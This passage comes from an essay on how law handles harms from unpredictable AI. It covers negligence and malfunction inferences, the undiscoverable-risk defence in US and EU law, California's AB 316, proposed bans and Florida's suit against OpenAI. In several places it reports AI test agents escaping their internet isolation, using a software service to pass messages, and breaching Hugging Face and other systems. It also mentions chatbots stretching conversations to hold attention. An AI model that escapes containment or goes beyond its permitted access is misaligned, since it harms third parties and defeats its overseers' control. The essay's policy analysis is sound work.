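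### A middle rule for malfunctions

Ramakrishnan wants negligence law to spare injured people most of the burden of proving what went wrong inside the company, as strict liability does. Under his proposal, a plaintiff who shows that a model clearly malfunctioned could take the case to a jury and win without further evidence of carelessness. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had been careful.

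Courts already reason this way about some accidents. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. He could not say who had dropped it or how, but the court held that barrels do not usually fall out of windows unless someone has been careless. Lior's view that a court may infer fault when a self-driving car runs a red light applies the same doctrine, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself").

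Ramakrishnan offers two definitions of a malfunction. The first covers behaviour that would be a serious crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, such as fraud. The second covers behaviour that violates a clear safety expectation of users or bystanders. A medical chatbot malfunctions if it invents plainly false information, but not if it suggests a plausible diagnosis that turns out to be wrong. A patient who received such a diagnosis would need other evidence of carelessness. This distinction protects useful but fallible services better than strict liability would. The stove fire would count as a malfunction under the second definition, because nobody expects an agent to light a stove in an empty kitchen at night.

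Weil also points out that a plaintiff who proves the developer skipped a safety test must still show that the test would have prevented her injury, which is hard when nobody can trace the model's reasoning. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman developed a fatal lung disease after a naval hospital told her to take too much of a drug. The court held that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a judge or jury may infer that the carelessness caused it.

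The malfunction rule is harder to justify for models that nobody can make safe. Suppose half of all developers are careful, half are careless, and people use both groups' agents equally often. If the careless developers' agents malfunction five times as often, five in six malfunctions come from a careless developer, so a malfunction is good evidence of carelessness. But if the best available care prevents only one malfunction in five, the proportion falls to five in nine, and a malfunction is very weak evidence of carelessness. A jury that found against the developer on that evidence alone would be imposing something close to strict liability without calling it that.

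Under Ramakrishnan's rule, a careful developer can still escape liability by rebutting the inference with its own evidence. If that evidence convinces the jury, the neighbour has to pay for the flat.

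## Statutes that accept or refuse the defence that a danger was unknown

In 1982, New Jersey's highest court rejected the defence that nobody could have discovered a product's danger when the manufacturer sold it, but two years later it largely accepted that defence. Its reasons in both cases bear on AI.

### Asbestos and grey teeth

In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982), pipefitters, power-company employees and other workers said that asbestos had given them lung diseases, including a rare cancer. Some had worked with asbestos since the 1930s, and they alleged that the products carried no warning until the 1960s. The manufacturers replied that until then doctors had thought only workers in asbestos textile mills were in danger. That was doubtful, since a federal judge in Texas had dated the industry's knowledge to the mid-1930s. The New Jersey Supreme Court assumed that the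 manufacturers were right and still refused them the defence that the danger was unknown.

The court's main reason was that strict liability concerns the safety of the product, not the conduct of the manufacturer. Asbestos without a warning was unsafe, whether or not anyone could have known to add one. The court also thought that a product's price should cover the injuries it causes, so that manufacturers and buyers share the cost. The manufacturers objected that nobody can price an unknown hazard, and that the cost would end up in everyone's insurance premiums. The judges saw some truth in this but preferred spreading the cost to leaving the whole loss with the victims.

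They also gave two practical reasons. First, what scientists can discover depends partly on how much an industry spends on safety research, so making manufacturers pay for undiscovered hazards gives them a reason to spend more. Second, a jury deciding what someone could have known in 1940, for example, would have to listen to experts speculate about the history of science.

The argument about research applies even more strongly to AI developers than to the asbestos industry. Doctors could study asbestos without the manufacturers' help, but much of what anyone knows about a leading model comes from the company that built it. Rane and Ramakrishnan also worry about rewarding ignorance. Refusing the defence reduces that reward, because a developer that avoids looking for dangers would still have to compensate victims.

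The New Jersey Supreme Court's *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984) concerned the antibiotic Declomycin. Carol Ann Feldman's father, a doctor and pharmacist, said he had given it to her about seven times or more between 1960, when she was a baby, and the end of 1963. Her teeth grew in grey. The manufacturer said it had not known of this side effect, and the jury found in its favour.

The court ordered a new trial but accepted the principle behind the defence, that a manufacturer has to warn only of dangers it knew about or should have known about from reasonably obtainable information. The court wrote that a warning about an unknowable danger "warns one of nothing". Three of the judges had also joined the asbestos decision, *Beshada*. The court confined that decision to its own circumstances rather than overruling it, and remarked that the asbestos companies might have had some early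 information about the danger. If that is the difference between the cases, *Beshada* was not about an undiscoverable danger. New Jersey courts were still citing *Beshada* in 2020.

*Feldman* limits the defence that a danger was unknown. The manufacturer must prove that the information was unavailable, and the court holds the manufacturer to what an expert in the field would know. Complaints from doctors or consumers can be enough to require a warning before any definitive study exists. The duty to warn also continues after the sale, so a manufacturer that learns of a danger must take reasonable steps to tell existing customers.

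Those rules decided the appeal. In November 1962 the manufacturer proposed to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that all its tetracyclines, the group of antibiotics that includes Declomycin, carry a warning about teeth. The agency replied that it had almost no clinical evidence about Declomycin itself, and the company kept selling the drug without a warning until December 1963. The court found nothing in the FDA's rules that had prevented an earlier warning, so ignorance could not excuse the 1963 sales. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could lose the excuse because of user complaints and monitoring alerts, before any researcher publishes a paper on the danger.

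Most American courts now agree with *Feldman*. Massachusetts' highest court had once cited *Beshada* with approval, but in 1998 it too limited the duty to warn to dangers a manufacturer could reasonably have known about.

### Which knowledge counts in Europe

A 1985 European Community directive (a law that each member state must write into its own law) made manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not at fault. Article 7(e) let a manufacturer escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge, at the time it put the product into circulation, was not enough to reveal the defect.

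Britain's statute worded the defence in its own way, allowing it unless a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The European Commission sued, arguing that this turned strict liability into negligence, because a company could point to its industry's usual precautions. The European Court of Justice dismissed the complaint in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), partly because no British court had read the statute that way. The court also explained that the defence is judged against the most advanced accessible knowledge in any field, regardless of what the manufacturer knew or what its industry normally did.

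The court's adviser, Advocate General Tesauro, had illustrated the limit with a researcher in Manchuria who publishes in Chinese in a local journal. A European manufacturer could hardly be expected to find the article. AI developers are more likely to miss a finding because it is secret than because it was published somewhere remote. Any developer can read a paper on emergent misalignment once it is online, but probably can't see a rival's internal test results.

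Britain's High Court narrowed the defence further in *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001). Patients had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus but could not identify every infected bag. *The Hepatitis C case*, by the law firm CMS, reports that the judge rejected the defence because the risk was known, and it did not matter that nobody could find the defect in a particular bag. Litigation Letter reports the underlying principle that a producer who knows, or should know, of a defect continues to produce at its own risk.

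Similarly, an AI developer often knows that a few of its model's billions of outputs will be dangerous, but not which ones. If it has measured how often agents leave stoves on, it is like the blood authority and should lose the defence. The comparison is weaker for a behaviour that nobody has described. Hepatitis C was a specific virus that caused a specific disease, whereas knowing that models sometimes misbehave does not identify a particular defect. If such vague knowledge were enough to defeat the defence, it could never succeed for AI.

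### The new European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the 1985 rules for products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. It defines software as a product. According to its preamble, this includes AI systems that people use through the cloud, and the developers of those systems count as manufacturers. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

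Only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and the destruction of private data. The neighbour could therefore claim for the burnt flat, but Hugging Face, a company, could not claim for the break-in.

**Unexpected behaviour.** A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. When courts decide this, they must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after release. The preamble goes further and says that a company that builds a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" should still have to pay for any harm that results.

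That sentence seems to reject the whole argument that unpredictability excuses a developer, but a preamble only guides the interpretation of the articles, and Article 11(1)(e) keeps the undiscoverable-risk defence without any exception for AI. On one reading, a developer cannot argue that its product was not defective merely because nobody expected the behaviour, but it can still try to prove that the defect was undiscoverable. On the other, the capacity for unexpected behaviour is itself the defect. The developer knew about that capacity, so the defence would fail, as it did in the blood case. The first reading is more plausible, because the second would make the defence almost useless in AI cases, but courts have not yet chosen between them.

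**Control after sale.** The 1985 directive also excused a manufacturer if the defect probably arose after the product had left its hands. The new directive removes that excuse where the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. Control lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. A developer that runs its model on its own servers therefore cannot avoid liability by arguing that the model was safe at release and learned something dangerous later.

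Control also affects which knowledge counts. Article 11(1)(e) refers to what science could have revealed when the product reached the market "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". This is better read as requiring a developer to keep up with research for as long as it can update the model. A developer might argue that the word "or" lets it choose the release date, but that would make the rest of the phrase pointless. The passage of the preamble that explains the defence also mentions only the period of control, although a later passage repeats the "or".

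If an update or the system's continuous learning substantially modifies a model, the law treats the modified version as a new product that reaches the market on the day of the change. A model released in November 2026 could therefore come under the new directive after a large update in 2027.

**Proof.** Claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the court will presume a defect in any of three situations:

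- The developer fails to disclose relevant evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- The product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use.

If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. According to the preamble, machine learning is one example, and claimants do not have to explain how an AI system works internally. Developers can rebut all these presumptions. The rule on obvious malfunctions resembles the one Ramakrishnan proposes for negligence, but his would let a developer avoid liability by proving that it had been careful. Under the directive, care is not a defence, so the developer has to disprove the defect or its link to the damage, or establish a defence, such as that the defect could not have been discovered.

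EU member states generally may not make the rules stricter or more lenient, or cap what a manufacturer owes, but the undiscoverable-risk defence is an exception. A country that already denies the defence may keep doing so if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. Finland and Luxembourg denied it for all products under the 1985 directive. Other countries may abolish it for specific categories of product if this serves the public interest and is proportionate. They must first notify the Commission and wait up to six months for its non-binding opinion. A government could probably use this power for medical AI, for example, but not for all software at once.

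The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who sue for negligence. It would have let courts order developers to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a proven fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 after concluding that agreement was unlikely. Companies such as Hugging Face, and people whose losses are purely financial, therefore depend mainly on each country's own law.

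### What California's AB 316 removes

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, rules out a different defence. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). In its analysis of the bill, *AB 316* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee found no defendant who had won with that argument. Its main example was Air Canada's failed attempt to blame its chatbot.

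TechNet, an industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce accepted the bill's aim but feared that it would bar any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. According to the California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences defendants could still use. The final text lets them present any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and evidence that someone else was partly at fault.

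In the stove case, the developer could not avoid responsibility by arguing that the agent acted on its own. It could still argue that faulty wiring started the fire, that no reasonable developer would have anticipated such a fire, or that the smart-home company had removed a safety button. The smart-home company could not blame the agent's autonomy either, because the law also covers businesses that modify or use AI.

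It is harder to tell whether AB 316 allows a defence based on proximate cause. A developer might argue that the agent's decision was so independent and so strange that it broke the link between the company's conduct and the fire. The law seems to forbid the claim about independence but allow the one about strangeness. Lawyers will stress the strangeness, so AB 316 leaves the argument from unpredictability almost untouched. Baker Botts, a law firm, calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

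### Bills that would go further

California's legislature had already tried to regulate the most powerful models with SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required their developers to adopt safeguards against critical harms. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, objected in *Fortune* that developers cannot predict every use of their models. That is true, but the final version of the bill required only reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risks of very large harms, not prediction of every use. That standard is close to what negligence law would require. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because it covered models based on their cost and computing power rather than how dangerous their uses were.

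US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would let people sue AI developers under a federal version of product liability. Classifying AI as a product would help the neighbour with the burnt flat, but it would not by itself make developers liable for unknowable dangers, since American product law mostly follows *Feldman*. The bill had not become law by August 2026, when Axios described a statute on non-consensual intimate images as the main federal AI law so far.

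Other bills would protect developers who meet safety conditions. SB 813, which was before a California Senate committee in June 2025, would create a presumption against liability for harm from any model that an approved private body had certified, though a plaintiff could rebut that presumption. The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced that month, would protect developers when professionals such as doctors make mistakes with their products, if the developers publish technical details about those products. It had not passed by August 2026 either. The Illinois bill that OpenAI backed would also protect developers in return for published reports.

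These bills protect a developer that follows a procedure, whereas the undiscoverable-risk defence depends on what anyone could have known. A certified developer might therefore escape liability for a danger that a competent researcher could have found in a week. But the bills would also give developers a reason to publish what they know, which the threat of lawsuits tends to discourage. Whether this is a good trade depends on how strict the conditions are. Certification could make models safer if certifiers refuse weak applications and withdraw certificates after new discoveries, but it might not if they compete for developers' fees.

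### One undiscoverable harm under each rule

Suppose a developer releases a voice agent in January 2027. The agent keeps adjusting its speech to hold each listener's attention, and in some homes it drifts into a rhythm that causes seizures in people with a rare condition. No scientist yet knows the condition exists, so no test could have revealed the danger. Anna has a seizure in May and is badly hurt. In July a neurologist publishes a paper identifying the condition and its trigger. The developer could correct the agent remotely, but nobody there reads the paper. Ben is injured in the same way in September.

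| Rule | Anna, injured in May | Ben, injured in September |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Loses | Probably wins, since a careful developer would have found the paper and acted |
| *Beshada*, if a court extended it to AI | Wins | Wins |
| *Feldman* | Loses if the developer proves that the danger was unknowable | Probably wins, because the duty to warn continues after the sale |
| 2024 EU directive | Probably loses | Probably wins, because the developer still controlled the agent |
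| 2024 EU directive, in a country that denies the defence for such products | Wins | Wins |
| Negligence with AB 316 | Loses | Probably wins |
| SB 813, if the agent had a certificate | Loses | Must first overcome a presumption against him |

Most of the disagreement is about Anna. Suppose the agent has four million subscribers and injures 200 people before July, at an average cost of $100,000 each. The total is $20 million, or $5 per subscriber. That is a trivial amount for each subscriber, but the loss could ruin a victim who had to bear it alone. This is the best argument for *Beshada*, and it does not depend on blaming the developer. However, the developer could not have added the $5 to its price in January, so its insurer, shareholders or later customers would have to pay, and they could not cover a loss of $200 billion.

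Ben's claim is strong under most of the rules because the developer could still correct the agent in September. Suppose instead that the developer had sold the model as a download, which customers ran on their own computers and the developer could not update. It could then argue that its control ended with the sale, so under the directive only the knowledge available in January counts, and Ben might lose as well. A developer that wants to keep the defence therefore has a reason to release its models in the form that is hardest to repair.

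## Unpredictability as a reason to restrict or ban

Anna still has her seizure whichever liability rule applies. The prospect of paying damages may make a developer more careful, but some people think this is not enough protection against the worst harms.

1. The system can cause grave harm.
2. Its makers cannot set a limit on what it will do.
3. Making them pay afterwards would neither repair such harm nor deter it.
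4. Nobody should therefore deploy the system until its makers can set that limit.

The conclusion does not follow from these premises alone. When surgeons began to use ether in 1846, they knew it could kill patients but could not predict which ones, and no payment could undo a death. All three premises were true of ether, but a ban would have meant operating on people who were awake. The argument also needs the premise that doing without the system in the meantime would do less harm than the system might.

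### Testing the premises

Whether an AI system can cause grave harm depends largely on what people connect it to. The legal scholar Noam Kolt imagines one managing energy use at water treatment plants. It could cut carbon emissions enormously, or it could meet its target by switching the plants off. The same model would endanger hardly anyone if it only planned dinner parties. Some abilities are dangerous almost anywhere, though. Kolt mentions that people can use drug discovery tools to design chemical weapons.

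*Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behaviour by models. Most of those they had examined had caused no known harm in the real world. So many incidents make a serious accident more likely, but they are weak evidence of how bad it would be.

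Developers can limit what an agent is able to do without predicting what it will do, so the premise about limits is separate from any claim about prediction. If someone in the kitchen has to press a button before the household agent can use the stove, the button limits what the agent can do with the stove, however oddly it behaves. Such limits work only if the agent can't get around them. OpenAI believed that it had cut its test agents off from the internet, but they got out through a flaw that nobody knew about. The premise is therefore plausible for an agent that is good at hacking and has wide access to computers, but usually false for one that can't reach anything dangerous without a person's help.

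Having to pay for damage doesn't deter a developer when the damage exceeds what the developer owns. Kolt adds that developers are unlikely to pay for harm spread across a whole society. This would be true even of a company with unlimited money. Suppose a chatbot's bad advice costs 100 million people $3 each, or $300 million in total. Nobody will sue over $3, and a group that sued together would still have to prove what the advice had cost its members.

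The fact that a harm is irreparable is a much weaker reason for a ban, since road deaths are irreparable too and no country bans cars. The premise about payment is strongest for harms that are too large for the developer to pay for or too diffuse for anyone to claim compensation. It is weak for the kitchen fire, where a court can identify the victim and the developer can afford to compensate them.

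### Perrow and the normal accident

The sociologist Charles Perrow made the classic case that some technologies will fail in ways nobody can foresee. His *Normal Accidents* (1984) opens with the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. As Ohio University's *Book Review* retells it, a leak of perhaps a cup of water probably caused the false signal that stopped two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but they pushed against valves that maintenance workers had left closed two days earlier, and a repair tag hid one of the two lights that would have shown this. A relief valve opened, as it should have, but then failed to close. The control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed it had closed. All four failures happened within thirteen seconds. The valve stayed open for 140 minutes, and about a third of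 the coolant escaped.

Perrow blamed two features of the plant. It was interactively complex, meaning that separate small faults could combine in ways its designers had not imagined, and tightly coupled, meaning that trouble spread between parts faster than people could work out what was happening. He called accidents in such systems "normal" because they result from the system's structure, even if they are rare. Extra safeguards may not help, since they add complexity. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown, according to a summary of the book on a University of York website.

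OpenAI described the Hugging Face breach as a rare and unexpected confluence of events, which is close to Perrow's definition of a normal accident. OpenAI offered this description as a defence, but Perrow would have counted it against the whole system, because if small faults can combine in ways that nobody can list, another combination will follow. The breach also fits his warning about safeguards. To keep its agents offline, OpenAI had given them a separate service for obtaining software, and the agents used that service to exchange messages.

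Perrow did not want to abandon every system of this kind. He sorted technologies by how much damage their accidents could do and how costly it would be to manage without them.

- **Abandon:** nuclear weapons and nuclear power, whose accidents could be catastrophic and which he thought people could replace at a reasonable cost.
- **Restrict:** genetic engineering and some shipping, which offer large benefits or are hard to replace, but which people could run with much less risk.
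- **Tolerate and improve:** chemical plants, air travel, mining and cars, among others.

Chemical plants and aircraft are complex and tightly coupled too, yet Perrow would keep them. In his scheme, unpredictability is a reason to examine a technology closely, but the stakes and the alternatives determine what to do about it.

His verdict on nuclear power shows how easily such a comparison goes wrong. According to Ohio University, he left out the main harms of burning fossil fuels because they are diffuse and happen by design, not by accident. Coal smoke has killed far more people than nuclear accidents, so a country that closes its reactors and burns more coal trades an unpredictable danger for a larger, predictable one. Supporters of a ban on AI drivers or AI diagnosis could make the same mistake if they counted the machines' strange failures but ignored the ordinary errors of tired drivers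 and overworked doctors.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, replied to Perrow by studying organisations that run hazardous systems with remarkably few disasters, such as aircraft carriers, air traffic control and some nuclear power stations. These "high-reliability organisations" train constantly, keep backups, encourage people to report their own mistakes, and let whoever knows most take charge in an emergency. On a carrier, even a junior sailor who sees a hazard can stop a landing. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons and found so many close calls that he mostly sided with Perrow.

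The Berkeley research supports AI developers' case only if they behave like those organisations, which OpenAI did not do in the weeks before the Hugging Face breach. AI developers also have little experience with their most capable models, because they replace them every few months. In *Beyond Body Counts*, his review of Perrow's book, Kelman asked how far continued experience with a technology would make its interactions less surprising. The nuclear industry had a similar lack of experience at the time of Three Mile Island, when fewer than 35 of the world's roughly 500 reactor-years came from reactors that large.

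After the Fukushima disaster, Perrow (2011) still maintained that normal accidents would happen despite the best attempts to prevent them. If he was right, even a well-run and well-regulated developer will eventually have one. Society can tolerate an accident that results in a stolen code repository, but perhaps not one that could cause an epidemic.

### The responsibility gap

Another argument for a ban is that when some machines cause harm, whether great or small, no person can fairly be held responsible for it. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a responsibility gap. He reasoned that people are responsible only for what they can control, and that the makers of a machine that keeps learning cannot control or predict what it will do. Society would have to accept the gap or stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic.

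Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, recommended stopping, at least in war. He imagines a pilotless aircraft whose AI deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has reasons for doing so, perhaps to frighten the enemy or to save the cost of guarding prisoners. If a human pilot had done this, prosecutors would charge the pilot with a war crime. Sparrow considers whom they could charge instead:

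- The designers built the aircraft to make its own decisions, and the more its decisions are its own, the less they belong to the designers.
- The officer who sent it did not order this attack and could not have known that it would happen.
- The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can meaningfully punish it.

Sparrow thinks a just war requires that someone can answer for each death, because otherwise "we treat our enemy like vermin". He therefore thinks using the weapon would be wrong. He accepts that war sometimes causes deaths for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to a weapon that typically leaves nobody to blame, even if it would kill fewer civilians than human soldiers do.

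Many philosophers deny that the responsibility gap exists or matters. *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2017 conference paper, argues that programmers can be held responsible because they control when and how a weapon learns and can predict its general behaviour. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* points to existing legal doctrines that deal with people who do wrong through others. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a person of high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does. Punishing a general for something she could not have prevented looks more like scapegoating than justice, but having to sign such a promise would make her think hard before using a weapon she didn't trust.

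Sparrow's argument is weaker outside war. He was writing about machines with something like beliefs and desires, and he did not think that missiles that only guide themselves to a target raise new ethical questions. He also conceded that requiring a person to approve every strike would avoid the problem for a while, though he expected battle to become too fast for this.

For civilian AI, the gap mostly concerns punishment. Under strict liability, a court can make a developer pay for the burnt flat without blaming anyone. If an agent kills someone even though everybody took proper care, nobody will go to prison, just as nobody does when a careful driver's brakes fail and someone dies. The Hugging Face case involved plenty of human conduct to judge, including the decision to resume the tests.

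### The Red Cross proposal on autonomous weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross raised a more practical objection in May 2021, when it asked governments to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The laws of war already require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to limit the effects of an attack. A commander who can't tell what a weapon will hit can't obey those rules, so unpredictability is almost enough reason by itself to ban such a weapon. The Red Cross also asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limiting the targets, area and length of an operation and requiring that a person be able to intervene.

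Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under a treaty on conventional weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross called for a binding treaty by 2026. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with Russia opposed, to hold further consultations. The Geneva group had to report to a review conference in November 2026, but its task was only to draft elements of a possible agreement, so governments would still have to negotiate the treaty itself.

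### Fully autonomous agents and superintelligence

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face made a similar argument about civilian AI. They argue that the risk to people grows with the amount of control people hand over, and they rank systems by how much control the model has. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successively higher levels, the model chooses between paths, decides how to use tools, and decides whether to carry on with further steps. At the highest level, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs new code beyond any limits that people set in advance. Mitchell and her colleagues oppose building systems at that level.

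In 1980, American computers falsely showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. People checked other warning systems and found no sign of an attack. An automatic system designed to put speed above certainty might have started a war.

The ranking has merit, because every decision a model makes for itself multiplies the paths it might take. But the danger also depends on what the agent controls. A fully autonomous agent inside a video game can hurt nobody, while a much simpler one that opens the gates of a dam could drown a town. Whether an agent counts as fully autonomous also depends on whether its limits hold. OpenAI's agents had limits on 8 July, at least on paper, so a rule against fully autonomous agents would arguably have permitted them until they escaped.

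Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the companies building general-purpose AI do not fully understand how it works inside or know how to control it. In the testimony, published on openparliament.ca, he was discussing offensive pictures made with Grok, a general-purpose model from Elon Musk's company xAI. He said liability under existing law should deal with present harms. He worries more that developers will keep scaling up systems with the same underlying problem until they reach superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. ControlAI wants governments to prohibit superintelligence.

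Miotti is right that developers do not fully understand their models, but they may still be able to limit what the models do. Doctors used anaesthetics safely for more than a century without knowing how they worked, because they had learned from experience which doses were dangerous. Experience with earlier models is a poor guide to a system much more capable than any of them, so the argument from developers' ignorance is more persuasive about superintelligence than about Grok's pictures.

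In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The first condition matches the numbered argument, except that the ban applies to development and not just deployment. The second is unrelated to predictability, since even a perfectly understood superintelligence would be banned without strong public support.

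### A presumption that testing can rebut

Rane would also restrict AI, but only where decisions carry a "significant possibility of harm to humans". In those cases, the law would presume that AI should not be used. A developer or deployer could rebut this with the same kinds of evidence they could use against her other presumption, that AI behaviour is hard to predict. If the data and code behind their tests contained trade secrets, Rane would let trusted outsiders examine them under secure conditions.

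She would also require a new review whenever someone puts a tested model to a new use. Her example is a tool trained to help with bail decisions and later sold for sentencing. The requirement suits narrow tools, but people put a general agent to new uses every day, so a regulator would have to approve broad categories of use or delay nearly every new use. Drug law is more relaxed, since doctors may prescribe an approved medicine for conditions its makers never tested it on.

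Rane overstates the problem when she writes that the main developers do not publish tests of how their systems could go wrong. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish safety reports with their new models. But each company chooses what to report, so her demand for independent testing still makes sense.

A presumption has the advantage that regulators don't need to prove a model is dangerous. Uncertainty counts against the developer, who can reduce it by investigating. Unlike a plain ban, the presumption also specifies what evidence would lift the restriction. However, if only courts apply it, it will mostly take effect after someone has been hurt and has sued. To prevent harm, a regulator would have to apply it before the system goes into use.

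### Florida's request for an injunction

Florida has asked a court to restrict OpenAI on similar grounds. In June 2026 the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued the company and Sam Altman in Highlands County. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses them of marketing ChatGPT as safe and reliable despite knowing its dangers, and asks the court to end what it calls a public nuisance. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports that the ten counts include negligence, strict liability and deceptive trade practices. A federal judge sent the case back to state court, according to Dickerson's *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026).

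On 28 September Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, and stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations to hold users' attention (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). His lawyers cite the Hugging Face breach, an attack on the coding service RubyGems, attempts to hack US government websites and an agent's access to an Australian government health portal. Sutton (2026), in *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*, notes that OpenAI's systems sometimes did such things without the company's knowledge. The request goes further than the August letter in which 15 attorneys general asked OpenAI to suspend its hacking tests.

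Florida courts normally grant a temporary injunction only if the applicant is likely to win the case, irreparable harm is likely without the order, damages would not be an adequate remedy, and the order would serve the public interest. The damages requirement is the legal version of the premise about payment. Uthmeier can argue that money does not make up for the death of a teenager, which supports his request about minors. The death of a ChatGPT user and misleading advertisements are harder to connect with an order to stop building new models. The hacking incidents fit that order better, but most of their known victims are outside Florida.

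Uthmeier's lawyers also argue that OpenAI's leaders have publicly endorsed a slowdown: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." OpenAI's spokesman replied that it wants policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". The two positions are consistent, because a company can sincerely want a rule that binds everyone and still object to stopping alone. According to Walker and Lotz, OpenAI had recently paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. News outlets had reported no ruling on the injunction by early December.

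### Other unpredictable things that the law allows

Opponents of restriction point out that people already live with a lot of unpredictability. For example, nobody can predict which patients will have a rare reaction to a drug. But drugs reach pharmacies only after trials and official approval, so the comparison supports licensing AI more than leaving it unregulated.

Requiring approval before a product is sold can protect people from a danger that nobody has identified, as the history of thalidomide shows. In 1960 an American company asked the FDA to approve the drug as a sedative. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application, thought the evidence of safety was too weak and kept asking for more. She did not know that thalidomide damages unborn children, but to withhold approval she only had to find that the company had not shown the drug to be safe. Doctors elsewhere established the danger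 only in late 1961. By then mothers in other countries had taken the drug, and around 10,000 children were born with severe injuries. The United States had very few cases. Negligence law could not have achieved this, because it covers only harms that a careful company would have foreseen.

One objection to restricting AI for its unpredictability is that human employees are unpredictable too, and employers can't read their minds. Rane answers that people are good at anticipating one another because they have similar bodies and upbringings and share much of their experience, whereas an AI system can seem human and still fail in ways no human would. The threat of dismissal or prison also deters employees from misconduct.

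Copies of an AI model are also more likely than people to fail at the same time. Suppose a bank has 10,000 clerks, and each independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing this year. The bank should expect about one thief. If it replaces them with 10,000 copies of one agent, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that a hidden flaw will make every copy steal, the expected number of thieves is still one. But in almost every year there will be none, and in the rare bad year there will be 10,000 on the same day. Few banks could survive that, though most could survive the occasional theft by a clerk.

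Financial markets resemble the agents more than the clerks, because traders panic together. American exchanges halt trading for a time when share prices fall by a set percentage in a day. This limits the damage whatever caused the fall, and regulators don't have to predict the panic. An automatic stop would work the same way on agents that all suddenly begin doing the same unusual thing.

### What a ban costs

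Delay can also kill people. During the AIDS epidemic of the 1980s, patients who would die before the trials ended protested outside the FDA's headquarters, and the agency sped up access to experimental drugs.

Suppose a diagnostic model would save 1,000 lives a year, and a regulator holds it back for six months of testing. The delay means 500 people die who would have been saved. If the model might also cause a disaster that kills a million people, the testing is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of the disaster by more than 500 in a million, or 1 in 2,000. Evidence could help establish whether it does. If the disaster would kill all eight billion people, a reduction of 1 in 16 million is enough. Nobody can estimate a probability that small, so the calculation would justify almost any delay, even with very little evidence.

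Kolt recommends that regulators give extra weight to the worst outcomes, because people tend to overlook unlikely disasters. This is sound advice when the risk is a million deaths, but the extreme case needs a safeguard, such as requiring supporters of a ban to describe a credible route from the model to the disaster. Otherwise anyone could justify a ban by imagining a large enough catastrophe. A ban that lasts until the makers can limit the system's behaviour may also never end, and the loss of 1,000 lives a year would continue for as long as it lasted.

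A ban in one place may move the activity elsewhere. If Florida stopped OpenAI from training new models, developers in China would continue, and so would Anthropic and Google. Any resulting disaster would not be confined to the country that allowed the training. This is a strong objection to a national ban on building models, but a much weaker one to a ban on using them for a particular purpose. A government that forbids AI agents from controlling its power grid protects the grid wherever the developer is based.

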